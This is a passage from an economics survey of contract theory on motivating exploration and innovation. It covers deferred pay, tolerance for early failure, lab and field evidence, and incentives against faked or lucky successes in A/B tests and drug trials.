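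Private findings can also hurt the agent who has them. In another of Li's examples, the principal runs the research stage for six periods if she can see the findings but for only five if she can't. The agent's payoff falls from 0.35 to 0.21.

### Where the posted schedule reaches its limits

The result depends on a finding being proof that the project is good. If a bad project can also produce findings, the agent keeps learning after a finding, and the principal must pay him more the longer she wants him to continue. She must then choose a separate length of work for each possible report, and the agent can combine idleness and concealment in many ways. Li does not solve this case in general, but proves that a posted schedule is nearly optimal when misleading findings are rare.

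The principal must also be able to commit to future bonuses. If she could set each bonus only one period at a time, she would cut it to 2 as soon as she learned of a finding. The agent would foresee this and could again prefer to hide the finding.

Bad news can be easier to deal with. Suppose it comes often enough that hearing nothing is encouraging, and a bad project is not worth continuing. The principal then offers bonuses that just cover the effort of an agent who has heard nothing. An agent who gets bad news finds these bonuses too low and stops, as the principal would want. She therefore collects the whole first-best surplus without seeing his findings.

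If even a bad project is worth working on, the principal must offer a discouraged agent a high bonus to keep him at work. The main worry is then that an optimistic agent will pretend to be discouraged to get it. When neither side discounts the future, the principal lets the agent stop after bad news if a success is worth less than a certain amount. Above that amount, she offers every agent the high bonus until he succeeds.

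## How can pay steer what the agent tries, and does it work in practice?

In the learning models so far, the agent had one project, and the principal had to keep him working on it. An agent may also work hard on the wrong thing. An engineer can refine a product he already understands or try a design that will probably fail, and a scientist can extend last year's results or start on a new question. If the principal can't see which option the agent chose, paying him for every success may push him towards the familiar one, because a new method usually brings fewer successes at first.

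### Paying later instead of paying more

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this choice over two periods. In each period, the agent can use a familiar method with a known chance of success or a new one with an unknown chance. The new method is less likely to work at the first attempt, but if it does, it becomes more likely than the familiar one to work the next time.

Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method succeeds with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.1 if it is bad, and it is good with probability 0.4. The first attempt with the new method succeeds with probability 0.42. After a success, the chance that it works again is 0.79, so the agent should keep using it. After a failure, the chance that it works next time is 0.16, so he should return to the familiar method.

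| | Familiar method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in period 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Chance of success in period 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Expected number of successes | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Chance of two successes | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Exploring is only slightly better, because the loss in the first period cancels most of the gain in the second. Suppose that trying the new method also costs the agent a one-off amount e, such as the time spent learning it, and ignore shirking for now. If the principal pays him the same bonus for every success, exploring earns him only 0.04 of a bonus more than the familiar method. The bonus must therefore be at least 25e. She expects to pay it 1.04 times, so exploration costs her at least 26e.

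If the principal pays only for a success in the second period, exploring raises the agent's chance of the bonus by 0.12. A bonus of 8.33e is then enough to make him explore. She pays it with probability 0.62, so her expected cost is about 5.2e. The first-period bonus was expensive because it rewarded him for staying with the familiar method.

She can lower her cost further, to about 4.1e, by paying only for two successes in a row. Her cost depends on the percentage by which exploring makes the rewarded result more likely. Exploring makes two successes 32% more likely and a second-period success 24% more likely, but it raises the total number of successes by only 4%.

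### When the agent can also do nothing

In Manso's full model, the agent has limited liability and can shirk, which costs him nothing and sometimes succeeds by luck. Suppose shirking succeeds a quarter of the time, and the agent bears a cost of 1 each time he uses the familiar method and 1.5 each time he uses the new one. Manso's formulas then give the cheapest contract for each plan.

| Results in periods 1 and 2 | Pay to encourage the familiar method | Pay to encourage exploration |
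|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 8 | 10 |
| Success, failure | 4 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 4 | 4 |
| Failure, failure | 0 | 0 |
| Expected pay | 4.00 | 4.46 |
| Agent's expected cost | 2.00 | 2.71 |

The contract for the familiar method is ordinary pay for results, with 4 for each success. Under the contract for exploration, pay also depends on the order of the results. An agent who fails and then succeeds gets 4, while one who succeeds and then fails gets nothing. The contract pays nothing for an early success followed by a failure because this has a 25% chance of happening when the agent uses the familiar method, compared with 9% when the agent explores.

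The 4 paid for a recovery is what Manso means by tolerance for early failure. After a failed experiment, the agent goes back to the familiar method and needs the usual bonus to work at it. He can no longer earn the 10, but he starts the second period on the same terms as an agent who never explored.

The agent earns a rent of 1.75 under this contract, less than the 2.00 he earns from the familiar method. His rent is smaller because the principal withholds the reward for the first period until she has seen the second, and two successes in a row are good evidence that he did not shirk at the start. The smaller rent can lead her to favor exploration too much. If a success is worth 15 to her, she earns 11.14 from exploration and 11.00 from the familiar method, although the familiar method creates more total value (13.00 against 12.89). In the earlier models, rents instead made her stop exploration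 too early.

### Paying for an early failure

Sometimes the principal should pay a bonus for failure rather than just tolerate it. Manso calls exploration radical when an early failure is stronger evidence that the agent explored than two successes are. The new method in the example is not radical, because exploring makes an early failure only 16% more likely.

Now suppose that the familiar method succeeds 80% of the time, while the new one either always works, with probability 3/4, or never does. Exploring raises the expected number of successes in two tries from 1.6 to 1.7. It makes an early failure 25% more likely and two successes only 17% more likely. If, as before, trying the new method costs the agent a one-off e and he never shirks, a bonus for an early failure costs the principal 5e on average, while a bonus for two successes costs her 6.8e.

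If the agent can shirk, a failure bonus also rewards him for doing nothing, so the principal must raise the bonus for two successes at the same time. Manso finds that she uses failure bonuses only if exploration is radical and the new method takes so much effort, relative to the familiar one, that the agent is tempted to switch back. Under such a contract, an agent who fails twice can earn more than one who succeeds and then fails.

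Paying for failure is justified in fewer situations than tolerating it. In the example Manso graphs, the familiar method works half the time, while the new one works 30% of the time at first and 70% after a success. Exploration is radical with these numbers, but it yields 0.86 successes on average, compared with 1.00 for the familiar method. In the two-period model, a radical new method can raise the expected number of successes only if the familiar method works more than half the time. A longer horizon makes exploration more attractive because the agent can use a good new method for longer.

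Manso also notes that the new method might produce a big success that the familiar one could not, and the principal may want to reward such a success in the first period. He expects rewards for failure to be more common in practice, since big early successes are rare.

The failure bonus here encourages the agent to move away from the familiar method, whereas in the models of Khalil and colleagues it helped separate agents with different private information. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) derives a similar bonus from advisers' concern for their careers.

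### Promises, dismissal and feedback

An agent who gives up early rewards has to trust the principal to pay later ones. If she can offer only one period's contract at a time, she can't get the agent in the first example to explore at all. A bonus for first-period success would encourage him to use the familiar method, which costs him less and is more likely to succeed, and a bonus for failure would encourage him to shirk. By Manso's formula, one-period contracts would work only if the new method cost the agent less than 88% as much as the familiar one. She can get him to use the familiar method without a long-term promise.

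The threat of dismissal after a failure can lower or raise the bonus the principal must pay, depending on whether the agent is more tempted to shirk or to use the familiar method. When the new method costs him 1.5, the main danger is that he will shirk, and the threat lets her cut the bonus for two successes from 10 to 9.17. When the new method costs him 2, the main danger is that he will use the familiar method, which is also the safer way to keep his job, so the threat forces her to raise the bonus from 15.75 to 16.75. In cases like this, she may do best to promise to keep the agent after a failure, even though she would then prefer to dismiss him.

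Feedback also matters when the principal can judge the first result but the agent can't, as may happen when an investor knows the market better than the inventor. Without feedback, the agent can't tell whether to continue with the new method. Using it in both periods yields 0.84 successes on average, and switching back whatever the first result yields 0.92, so exploration is no longer worthwhile. Manso shows that a principal who wants the agent to use the familiar method throughout should give him no feedback, since news about the first period would only give him more ways to depart from the plan.

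Manso argues that some unpopular features of executive pay may encourage exploration. Share options that managers cannot exercise for several years reward late success. Severance pay and options that are repriced after the share price falls reduce what managers lose from an early failure. Such terms also protect managers who perform badly, as critics object, but a firm that wants its managers to explore may need some of that protection.

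He also describes how Bank of America used 25 branches to test new services and set the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year, evidently because the team still worried about its standing despite having permission to fail. Its leader explained that the rest of the bank would not accept the team if it had too many failures. Senior executives considered raising the target to 40%.

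Budgets can discourage exploration much as bonuses can. In *Rewarding Successes Discourages Experimentation*, Terai and Glazer (2017) consider a principal who divides a fixed budget among several risk-averse agents and gives more to those whose projects turned out best. The agents may all choose the same project, although she would prefer them to try different ones. She can restore some variety by committing to cut the total budget if nobody achieves the better result.

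### How many approaches to try

Manso's agent has one new method to consider, while Wu's entrepreneur can keep coming up with new approaches, each at a cost to himself. As noted in the discussion of fixed shares, he tries too few approaches and spends too long on each.

A small example shows why. Suppose each approach is sound with probability 1/2, and a trial of a sound approach succeeds half the time. A success is worth 24, a new approach costs the entrepreneur 1.5, and there is time for one more trial. If his current approach has failed once, it has a 1/6 chance of succeeding next time, compared with 1/4 for a new one. Switching therefore adds 2 in expected value, more than the 1.5 it costs, so he should switch. But an entrepreneur with a half share gets only 1 of that gain, so he keeps his current approach. He would switch after two failures, when the old approach's chance of success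 has fallen to 1/10.

Wu then asks how the entrepreneur's share should change over time if the investor can commit to a schedule in advance. The answer depends on two opposing forces.

The first favours a falling share. A new approach helps both now and later, since the entrepreneur can keep working on it or come back to it. The investor therefore gains most from approaches that he opens early, and a share that shrinks with time gives him a reason to hurry. Wu measures the strength of this incentive by the fixed share that would make the entrepreneur search as broadly. At any moment it equals

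current share − (rate of change of the share) / (discount rate).

With a discount rate of 10% a year, a 40% share that falls by two percentage points a year motivates the agent as much as a fixed 60% share. A 40% share that rises at the same rate motivates him only as much as a fixed 20% share.

Wu proves that when both sides know how hard the problem is, the best schedule of this kind falls throughout. With the value of a success set to 1, the entrepreneur's share falls towards the cost of a new approach divided by the chance that the approach is sound. This is the lowest share at which the entrepreneur would look for a new approach. In one of Wu's illustrations, the cost is 0.5 and the chance is 0.85, so the share falls towards 59%. If the investor can't commit to a schedule, there is an equilibrium in which the investor offers the same share at every date. Compared with this constant share,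 the falling schedule produces a broader search at first but eventually a much narrower one.

Bergemann and Hege's investor also has reason to make the future less attractive, but her entrepreneur profits from delay. Wu's entrepreneur wants to succeed as soon as possible, and he and the investor disagree only about how many approaches he should pay for.

The other force, uncertainty about the problem's difficulty, favours a rising share. When an attempt fails, the entrepreneur can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard. As failures accumulate, he becomes more pessimistic about every approach, including those he has not yet thought of, so the investor has to offer him more to keep him looking. To isolate this effect, Wu considers an agent who has a single approach, known to be sound, and decides only how hard to work on a problem of unknown difficulty. In this case, the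 best share never falls while the agent is working.

When both forces operate, the share can change direction more than once. In one example, the entrepreneur is 95% sure that the problem is easy. The share first falls, as it would if he were certain, then rises as he starts to doubt it, and eventually falls again towards its lower limit. Wu proves that this final fall always occurs if even a hard problem can be solved and an optimal schedule of the kind he studies exists.

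These results do not cover schedules that drop suddenly to zero, because Wu's method requires the entrepreneur to adjust his search smoothly. An investor might do better with a simple deadline, but Wu leaves that question open.

### A lemonade stand in the laboratory

Ederer and Manso (2013) tested deferred pay in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, using a computer game at Harvard Business School. Each player ran a lemonade stand for 20 periods and chose its location, the price, the colour of the lemonade, and the amounts of sugar and lemon. A letter from the previous manager recommended a recipe that worked well in the business district and said he had never tried selling anywhere else. The school was the best location, but only with a very different product, so players who moved there without changing the recipe earned less.

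Ederer and Manso assigned players at random to different pay schemes. Profits and pay were in francs, worth one cent each.

| Pay | Players | Chose another location in periods 1–10 | Ended at the school | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 francs per period | 51 | 60% of the time | about 60% | 102 |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% of the time | about 40% | 96 |
| Half of the profits from periods 11–20 | 47 | 82% of the time | just over 80% | 111 |

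Players with deferred pay explored the most and earned the highest profits, although they were paid less on average than either of the other groups. Those who got half of all profits explored the least and earned the lowest profits, but the difference between them and the players on fixed pay is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Players with deferred pay put effort into the first ten periods even though they earned nothing for them, contrary to what a theory that considered only effort would predict. They took longer over their decisions in those periods than players on fixed pay did. Over the whole game, they spent 31 seconds on each decision, about the same as players paid for all profits, while those on fixed pay spent 24 seconds. Players on fixed pay were fairly willing to try other locations, but they were less systematic about it. Only 55% of them kept careful records of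 their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those with deferred pay.

Players might have read the pay scheme as a hint about the best strategy. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both profit-based schemes and let each roll a die to decide which one applied. The difference remained, with 69% of those who rolled deferred pay ending at the school, compared with 39% of those who rolled half of all profits.

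Two further groups had deferred pay with a threat of dismissal. Their game ended after period 10 if they had earned less than 800 francs by then, an amount players could comfortably earn by following the old manager's advice. In one of these groups, dismissed players received a small golden parachute of 250 francs. Among players who were not dismissed, 45% ended at the school in the group without the parachute and 65% in the group with it.

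The evidence that the threat discouraged exploration is strong. Players facing it chose another location only 47% of the time in the first ten periods, compared with 82% under deferred pay alone. The evidence for the parachute is weaker, because the figures of 45% and 65% exclude players who lost their stands (18% of one group and 27% of the other). When Ederer and Manso included these players and compared locations after ten periods, the parachute no longer made a statistically significant difference. It did raise the share of early periods spent at other locations from 47% to 59%.

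The lemonade game rewards exploration by design, so it can't show what deferred pay does when the new option is poor. A smaller experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 30 people searched for gold, included that case. In each of two periods, they could stay at home or pay a small cost to search a mountain. The familiar mountain yielded gold half the time. The new one yielded it always or never, and in three of the game's four versions players knew the odds. Each person played under several pay schemes.

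When the new mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 of the 30 tried it first when paid a tenth of the second period's gold, compared with 9 when paid a tenth of all the gold. The ordinary share would have had to be 27% rather than 10% to make exploration worthwhile. The gap has the same cause as the one between 26e and 5.2e.

When the chance was only 5%, most players on deferred pay stayed at home in the first period, because neither mountain was worth searching without pay. Their choices would have earned a principal 59 nuggets on average, compared with 76 under the ordinary share. Deferring pay is therefore a poor choice for a principal who thinks the familiar method is probably best.

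### Longer funding for scientists

The main field evidence comes from American biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; final version 2011) compares two ways of funding scientists. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for a specific project, usually for three to five years, and reviewers want to see preliminary results and a detailed plan. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research charity, chooses people instead of projects. It typically supports them for five years, expects to renew them at least once, and gives those it drops two more years of funding to wind down.

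Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the institute was as patient as it claimed to be. About 15% of its investigators lost their support at the first review, and 28% of those remaining lost it at the second. A scientist's recent record had a clear effect on the second decision but not on the first. This pattern is close to the contract Manso recommends, with a lenient early review and a demanding later one.

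They followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. A simple comparison with other researchers would mean little, because the institute picks people who already look exceptional. Appointees might have done just as well on NIH money. Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this selection problem in several steps:

- They compared the appointees with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, whom similar panels had chosen in the same fields but who still depended mainly on the NIH.
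- They estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from earlier high-impact papers, funding, gender and other characteristics. They dropped those with no good counterpart, which left 69 appointees and 348 prize winners, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled appointees.
- They compared the change in each scientist's output after the appointment date, so that lasting differences in talent would cancel out.

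By this method, appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39%. It raised the number among the most-cited 5% in the field by 55% and nearly doubled the number among the top 1%. The two groups had similar output for about three years after appointment and diverged only after four or five, which fits the idea that exploration takes time to produce results.

Appointees also changed direction more than the prize winners did. The subject keywords on their later papers overlapped about 10% less with those on their earlier ones, and a wider range of journals cited their work. NIH reviewers gave their grant applications worse scores than the prize winners', despite the appointees' stronger publication records. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that NIH review discourages exploration, though they concede that scientists with other funding may put less effort into their applications.

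They place particular weight on failures. Appointees published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. They argue that failures should not have become more common if the institute had only picked scientists who would have succeeded anyway. But the appointees also published 39% more papers overall, and a scientist who publishes more will have more failures even if each paper is no riskier. The two estimates come from different methods, so this comparison is rough. Still, the change in keywords is probably better evidence than the failures that the appointees explored.

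Azoulay and colleagues say they still can't rule out that the panels were good at spotting people who were about to branch out anyway. But they point out that universities nominate candidates, so adventurous scientists can't simply apply, and that the two groups had worked on similarly novel topics before the appointments.

Even if appointment caused the whole improvement, patience may not have been the reason, because the institute also provides more money, more freedom to change plans, better feedback and prestige. Azoulay and colleagues cite other evidence that the effect of prestige is small, but they can't isolate the effect of the money, and appointees did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. The study therefore supports the whole package more than any one part. It also concerns a small elite, and Azoulay and colleagues doubt that a funder could easily offer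 everyone the same terms.

### Replications and newer trials

Direct replications are scarce. Huang, Jiang and Li (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered a plan to repeat the lemonade experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The Chinese sample covers all five pay schemes, while the American sample covers only the three without dismissal. The trial was due to end in April 2026, and its registry entry, last updated in March 2026, lists it as ongoing and has no results.

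*The effects of prize structures on innovative performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2020) describes a newer field trial, run with a large life sciences company, that compared a single prize for the best innovation with the same total divided among the ten best. The single prize led to significantly more novel work, and the choice of scheme mattered much more for teams than for individuals. This suggests that concentrating rewards on exceptional results can encourage people to try unusual ideas, but the trial did not vary how the company treated early failures.

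## What happens when success can be faked or comes by chance?

A bonus for success rewards any result that looks like a success. In Manso's model this does limited harm, because a success from the familiar method is worth as much to the principal as one from the new method. But a scientist can also manipulate his data, and an engineer's useless feature can do well in a test by luck. The principal pays the same bonus for these results if she can't tell them from real successes.

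### Faking a success

*The Importance of Being Honest* (Klein, 2011) models an agent hired to investigate a hypothesis that may be false. At each moment he can investigate honestly, shirk, or use a method that produces apparent successes at a known rate whether or not the hypothesis is true. An honest investigation succeeds only if the hypothesis is true. The principal sees when successes occur but not how the agent got them, and the truth comes out too late to affect the agent's pay. Klein cites a 2009 review by Fanelli in which about 2% of scientists admitted falsifying data at least once, while about one in seven said that a colleague had.

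Suppose the hypothesis is true with probability 1/2. An honest trial succeeds half the time if the hypothesis is true, and a faked trial succeeds 30% of the time whether or not it is true. Either kind takes the agent one unit of effort. He gets one trial, and a second if the first succeeds.

A bonus for the first success can't keep him honest, however large it is, because honest work succeeds 25% of the time and faking succeeds 30%. In general, immediate bonuses fail whenever the believed probability that the hypothesis is true, times the success rate of honest work if it is true, is no higher than the success rate of faking. Each honest failure lowers that probability, so a bonus that works at first may stop working later.

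Now suppose the principal pays nothing for the first success and 10 for the second. An agent whose first success was honest knows that the hypothesis is true, so he has an even chance of a second. An agent who faked the first has learned nothing, and his best follow-up is to fake again.

| First trial | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of a second success | Expected gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
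| Honest | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Faked | 30% | 30% | −0.40 |

The faker now does worse than an agent who shirks, so the principal has to pay only enough to stop the agent from shirking, as if faking were impossible. Her expected payment is 1.25, of which 1 covers the effort of the first trial and 0.25 the effort of the second. In Klein's model time is continuous, so she can demand several further successes within a very short period, and the cost of the follow-up shrinks towards zero. A short follow-up also gives a faker little time to try honest work and go back to shirking if it disappoints him. But the agent then has a tiny chance of an enormous bonus, which would suit few people. Klein assumes that the agent doesn't mind the risk.

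The easier success is to fake, the more successes the principal must require before paying a bonus. If faking worked 40% of the time, a bonus of 10 for the second success would leave a faker with a profit of 0.20. The principal could remove that profit by paying 22 for a third success instead. If faking worked half the time, requiring more successes would not help, because a faker would succeed as often as an honest agent with a true hypothesis, and the honest agent's hypothesis might be false. Klein proves that honest work is impossible to motivate whenever faking produces successes at least as fast as honest work on a true hypothesis.

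The principal must also be able to commit to the contract. Because the agent is honest under it, she learns everything she wants to know from his first success, and would then rather close the project than pay for more.

If the principal chooses the deadline in Klein's model, she still gives up on the hypothesis too soon. This happens because the agent is tempted to wait for later rewards, as in the earlier learning models, and not because he can fake success. Replacing him at short intervals again solves the problem, provided that each new agent can see how much work his predecessors did.

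### Passing a test by luck

An agent has no need to cheat if the test is noisy enough. The firm in the model of Liu and colleagues tries out each new feature in an A/B test, which compares users who have the feature with users who don't. It launches the feature if the measured gain passes a fixed threshold. On launch, the engineer receives

β + max(αθ, −r),

where β is a launch bonus, θ is the feature's long-run value, α is his share of that value, and r is the most the firm can charge him for a harmful feature. He receives nothing if the feature fails the test. Testing costs him c in effort and costs the firm κ, and he runs the test if his expected pay is at least c.

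Suppose the engineer's only pay is a bonus of 100 when a feature passes a test, and each test costs him 2. A feature with no effect passes a one-sided 2.5% threshold one time in forty, so testing one earns him 2.5 on average. He gains 0.5 on average by testing a feature he knows is useless, while the firm pays for the test and any bonus and gets nothing. A bonus below 80 would remove his incentive to do this.

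The firm can usually offer far less than 80, because good features pass much more often than useless ones. Suppose each test costs the firm 6, and a feature worth 20 passes 40% of the time. Testing that feature yields 8 on average, which just covers the two sides' costs. A bonus of 5 is enough to make the engineer test it, but for a useless feature the same bonus is worth only 0.125 to him on average.

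The firm could instead give him a share of c/(c + κ), or 25%, and no bonus. He would then test the same features but keep more of the gains from the best ones. With this amount of noise, a feature worth 40 passes 93% of the time and creates a surplus of 29.1. The engineer gets 2.6 of this under the bonus and 7.3 under the share. A better feature raises his expected bonus only by passing more often, whereas under the share he is also paid more each time it passes.

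Liu and colleagues judge a contract by the fraction of the surplus it guarantees the firm, whatever the engineer knows about his feature. This is a worst-case criterion, like those used for agents with unknown options, but measured as a ratio. In the example, the bonus guarantees the firm 84% of the surplus and the share guarantees 75%.

In their main model, the firm knows one value the feature may have, called the default, and how likely it is. Only the engineer knows the alternative value. They prove that if the default is zero, a bonus alone is the best contract of this form, no matter how much the firm can charge him. Using the simple form seems to lower the guarantee only slightly. In one of their examples with a higher default, the best bonus guarantees 54.60%, while the best contract that never pays less for a better feature guarantees 55.22%.

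### When the firm cannot charge for the damage

A share of c/(c + κ) gives the engineer a fixed fraction of the surplus, both gains and losses, so he tests a feature only when it is worthwhile. If tests were perfectly accurate, this share would still work with a cap on his losses, because no harmful feature would launch. It fails when tests are noisy and his losses are capped.

Suppose a feature is equally likely to be worth 40 or to lose 1,000 through slow damage that the test doesn't detect. A damaging feature looks useless in the test and passes one time in forty. With the same costs as before, the firm and the engineer together lose 2.0 on average by testing this feature. If the engineer bore a quarter of all losses, he would expect to lose 0.5 and would not run the test. But if the firm can charge him no more than 10, he expects to gain 2.5, so he runs the test and the firm loses 4.5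 on average.

The cap matters most when the default is good enough to justify a test by itself. A moderately harmful alternative can then make the test a bad idea, because it sometimes passes. A very harmful one does not, because the test almost always catches it. A bonus alone can't lead the engineer to make this distinction, since it always rewards him more for a feature that passes more often. He has to bear some of the losses, and Liu and colleagues show that what the firm can do depends on the cap:

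| Cap on what the engineer can lose | Contract that gets the right tests run |
|---|---|
| Low | None |
| Medium | A share below c/(c + κ), plus a launch bonus |
| High | A share of c/(c + κ), with no bonus |

With a medium cap, the engineer escapes part of his share of the largest losses, so the full share would make him test too much. The firm has to lower the share and add a bonus to keep him willing to run worthwhile tests. With a low cap, that bonus would have to equal the most he can be charged. He would then lose nothing from a harmful launch, and no contract of this form would guarantee the firm any positive fraction of the surplus.

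The guarantee can also be zero under a higher cap, because the engineer's pay may exceed the whole surplus from a test that is barely worth running. If he bears a small enough part of the testing cost and the cap is not low, this danger disappears and the firm can keep nearly all of the surplus.

If the distribution the engineer knows for his feature's value could be any of a wide range, no combination of bonus and share gives a positive guarantee. A bonus alone works particularly badly for features that are usually harmful but occasionally extremely valuable. Such a feature may pass less often than a useless one, so a bonus low enough to discourage the useless feature also discourages the potentially valuable one.

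The amounts involved in these failures can be very small. In Liu and colleagues' numerical example with a good default, the two sides together lose about 0.0001 on the least worthwhile test, compared with testing costs of 0.75. They assume that the test measures a feature's true value plus normally distributed noise, so a seriously harmful feature almost never passes. The losses in the earlier example are large only because the test fails to detect the damage. A firm may also care little about its share of a tiny surplus, in which case it could ask for a guarantee only on tests whose surplus exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is high enough, a positive guarantee becomes possible, and with a good default the best contract then always includes a launch bonus.

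### Changing how results count

Liu and colleagues assume that the firm eventually learns what a feature is worth. But many firms have only the estimate from the test, and paying teams for large estimates rewards them for noise. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) shows that such pay leads teams to run too many imprecise tests of unambitious ideas, because noisier tests produce more lucky launches. The problem gets worse as tests become cheaper, for example through automation.

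Kessler pulls each estimate towards the average feature's effect, and pulls noisier estimates further, so that a team can no longer expect to gain from noise. Suppose true effects average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 5 then counts as 4 if its standard error is 0.5, but only as 1 if its standard error is 2.

Part of Amazon's customer-facing site switched to this kind of scoring in 2024. Kessler compared five months before the change with the same five months a year later. Teams ran about 15% fewer tests, the typical standard error fell by over 30%, and launches fell by more than half. Kessler estimates that the value of testing still rose by about 60%. That figure comes from the model rather than measured sales, and the site changed its launch criteria at the same time, so the new scoring may not account for all of the increase. On another part of the site, which kept the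 old scoring, teams ran more tests and precision hardly changed.

A stricter significance threshold does not reliably stop teams from being rewarded for chance results. Soumalias, Mudd and Zaidi (2026), in *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation*, prove that for any fixed significance level, a team paid according to its estimates can produce no value even when a great deal is available. In such cases, the team divides its users among many small, noisy tests of useless features and ignores the one good idea. The paper proposes using one group of users to decide whether to launch a feature and a fresh group to set the team's pay. In a simulation where teams had imperfect knowledge of their features, holding back a fifth of users for this purpose fell 11.6% short of the best possible value, compared with 42.1% when pay was based on the original estimates.

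In the fresh group, a useless feature is as likely to look harmful as helpful, so the method removes the reward for luck only if the firm counts bad results against the team. If the team can't lose money and has no other gains that bad results could reduce, it can still profit from luck.

### Changing the standard of proof

A drug regulator faces a similar problem but doesn't set the company's pay. In an example from *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022), a company can seek approval for a drug by running a $10 million trial. A useless drug has a 5% chance of approval and an effective one has an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million on the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. If companies then tested twenty useless drugs for every effective one,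 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

Bates and colleagues take the profit as given and adjust the test, rather than adjusting the pay for a given test as Liu and colleagues do. They require that the chance of approving a useless drug not exceed the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. This limit is 1% for the $1 billion drug. For the engineer with a bonus of 100 and a cost of 2, it would be 2%, so his firm could either tighten the test slightly or cut the bonus to 80.

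The condition is enough to deter a company from testing a drug it knows is useless, because the company pays for the trial. It is not enough for the engineer's firm, which pays most of the testing cost itself and so also wants to prevent tests of features that are only slightly useful.

The regulator may not know how profitable a drug would be. Bates and colleagues suggest letting the company propose a schedule of how much profit it may earn after each possible trial result. The regulator accepts any schedule under which the company would earn, on average, no more than the cost of the trial if the drug didn't work. Dividing such a schedule by that cost gives an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the drug doesn't work. A company that expects to earn $1 billion does best by choosing a test with a 1% error rate, which is the test a fully informed regulator would have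 set.

Bates and colleagues also apply their condition to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, assuming trial costs of $50 million. If a drug needs two successful trials, testing a useless one pays only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. The threshold falls to $10 billion if one strong trial is enough, and to about $1 billion under the loosest version, which requires success in only one of two trials. These figures overstate the incentive to test useless drugs because they leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation, and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, and companies also rarely know that a drug is useless.

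Later work covers other ways applicants respond to the rules. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), the regulator chooses a threshold that balances wrong approvals against wrong rejections, accounting for which companies will apply. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) considers a company that can stop its trial whenever the results look best. The regulator can grant permission to sell in stages, with each stage granted when an e-value accumulated over the trial reaches a set level. If the drug is useless, the e-value has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. With an entry cost of $10 million, the regulator could allow $100 million of profit at the first level and another $500 million at the second. Each stage is worth at most $5 million on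 average to a company with a useless drug, so the company can't expect to gain, whenever it stops.

A regulator can also change what the trial costs the company. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) proposes that the regulator pay part of the cost while the company tests in stages, and reports a gain in social utility of more than 35% over standard trials without stages. But a subsidy reduces what a company loses by testing a useless drug. Under Bates and colleagues' condition, a regulator who pays half the cost of a trial must halve the chance of a wrong approval.

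## How can a principal steer exploration without paying for results?

A competition regulator can only say in advance which mergers she will allow. She can't offer two companies a bonus for proposing the merger that is best for the public. A limit like this, set without payments, is a delegation rule. Firms often choose their investments in a similar way. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) cites a 1984 survey of 121 multinational firms in which 88% of respondents said that projects started at lower levels and 70% said that decision-making was centralised.

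Even a principal who could pay for results may prefer not to. If she can measure only one of the agent's tasks, a bonus for that task draws him away from the others. But restricting the agent has drawbacks too. She will sometimes turn down something she would have liked, and Falk and Kosfeld (2006) found in experiments that restricting people can make them less motivated.

### Setting a limit

Bengt Holmström started the formal study of delegation rules in work published in 1984. In his model the decision is a number, such as an amount to invest, and only the agent sees the circumstances that determine the right amount. The principal announces which amounts she permits, and the agent picks the one he likes best.

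Suppose the right amount to spend, for the principal, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the agent always wants to spend 20 more than that. Her loss is the square of the error. If she leaves him free, he overspends by 20 and she loses 400. If she fixes the amount at 50, she loses 833 on average. The best rule is a cap of 80, which reduces her average loss to 293. The cap limits the agent's spending when the right amount is between 60 and 100, and the average of those amounts is 80.

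If the agent wanted to spend only 10 more than the principal wanted, the best cap would be 90. Holmström showed that an agent whose wishes are closer to the principal's generally gets more freedom, provided the principal permits an unbroken range of amounts.

### Which finds should she accept?

An agent who has been searching can choose only from the few options he has found, and the principal doesn't know what they are. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a principal who can check the project the agent proposes but not the ones he leaves out.

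Their work began with a question about mergers. Suppose one possible merger would raise profits by 10 and cost consumers 3, and another would raise profits by 6 and benefit consumers by 4. A regulator who cares about the total prefers the second merger, which is worth 10 rather than 7. If she allows every merger with a positive total, the companies will propose the first. If she allows only mergers that don't hurt consumers, they will propose the second. But the stricter rule loses her 7 if the first merger is the only one possible.

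In an earlier version of the paper, Armstrong and Vickers (2008) work out the best rule when the number of projects is random and outside the agent's control. The rule sets the minimum a project must be worth to the principal for each possible gain to the agent. She should refuse some projects that would benefit her, because she loses almost nothing by refusing a project worth almost nothing to her, and the agent may then propose another worth much more.

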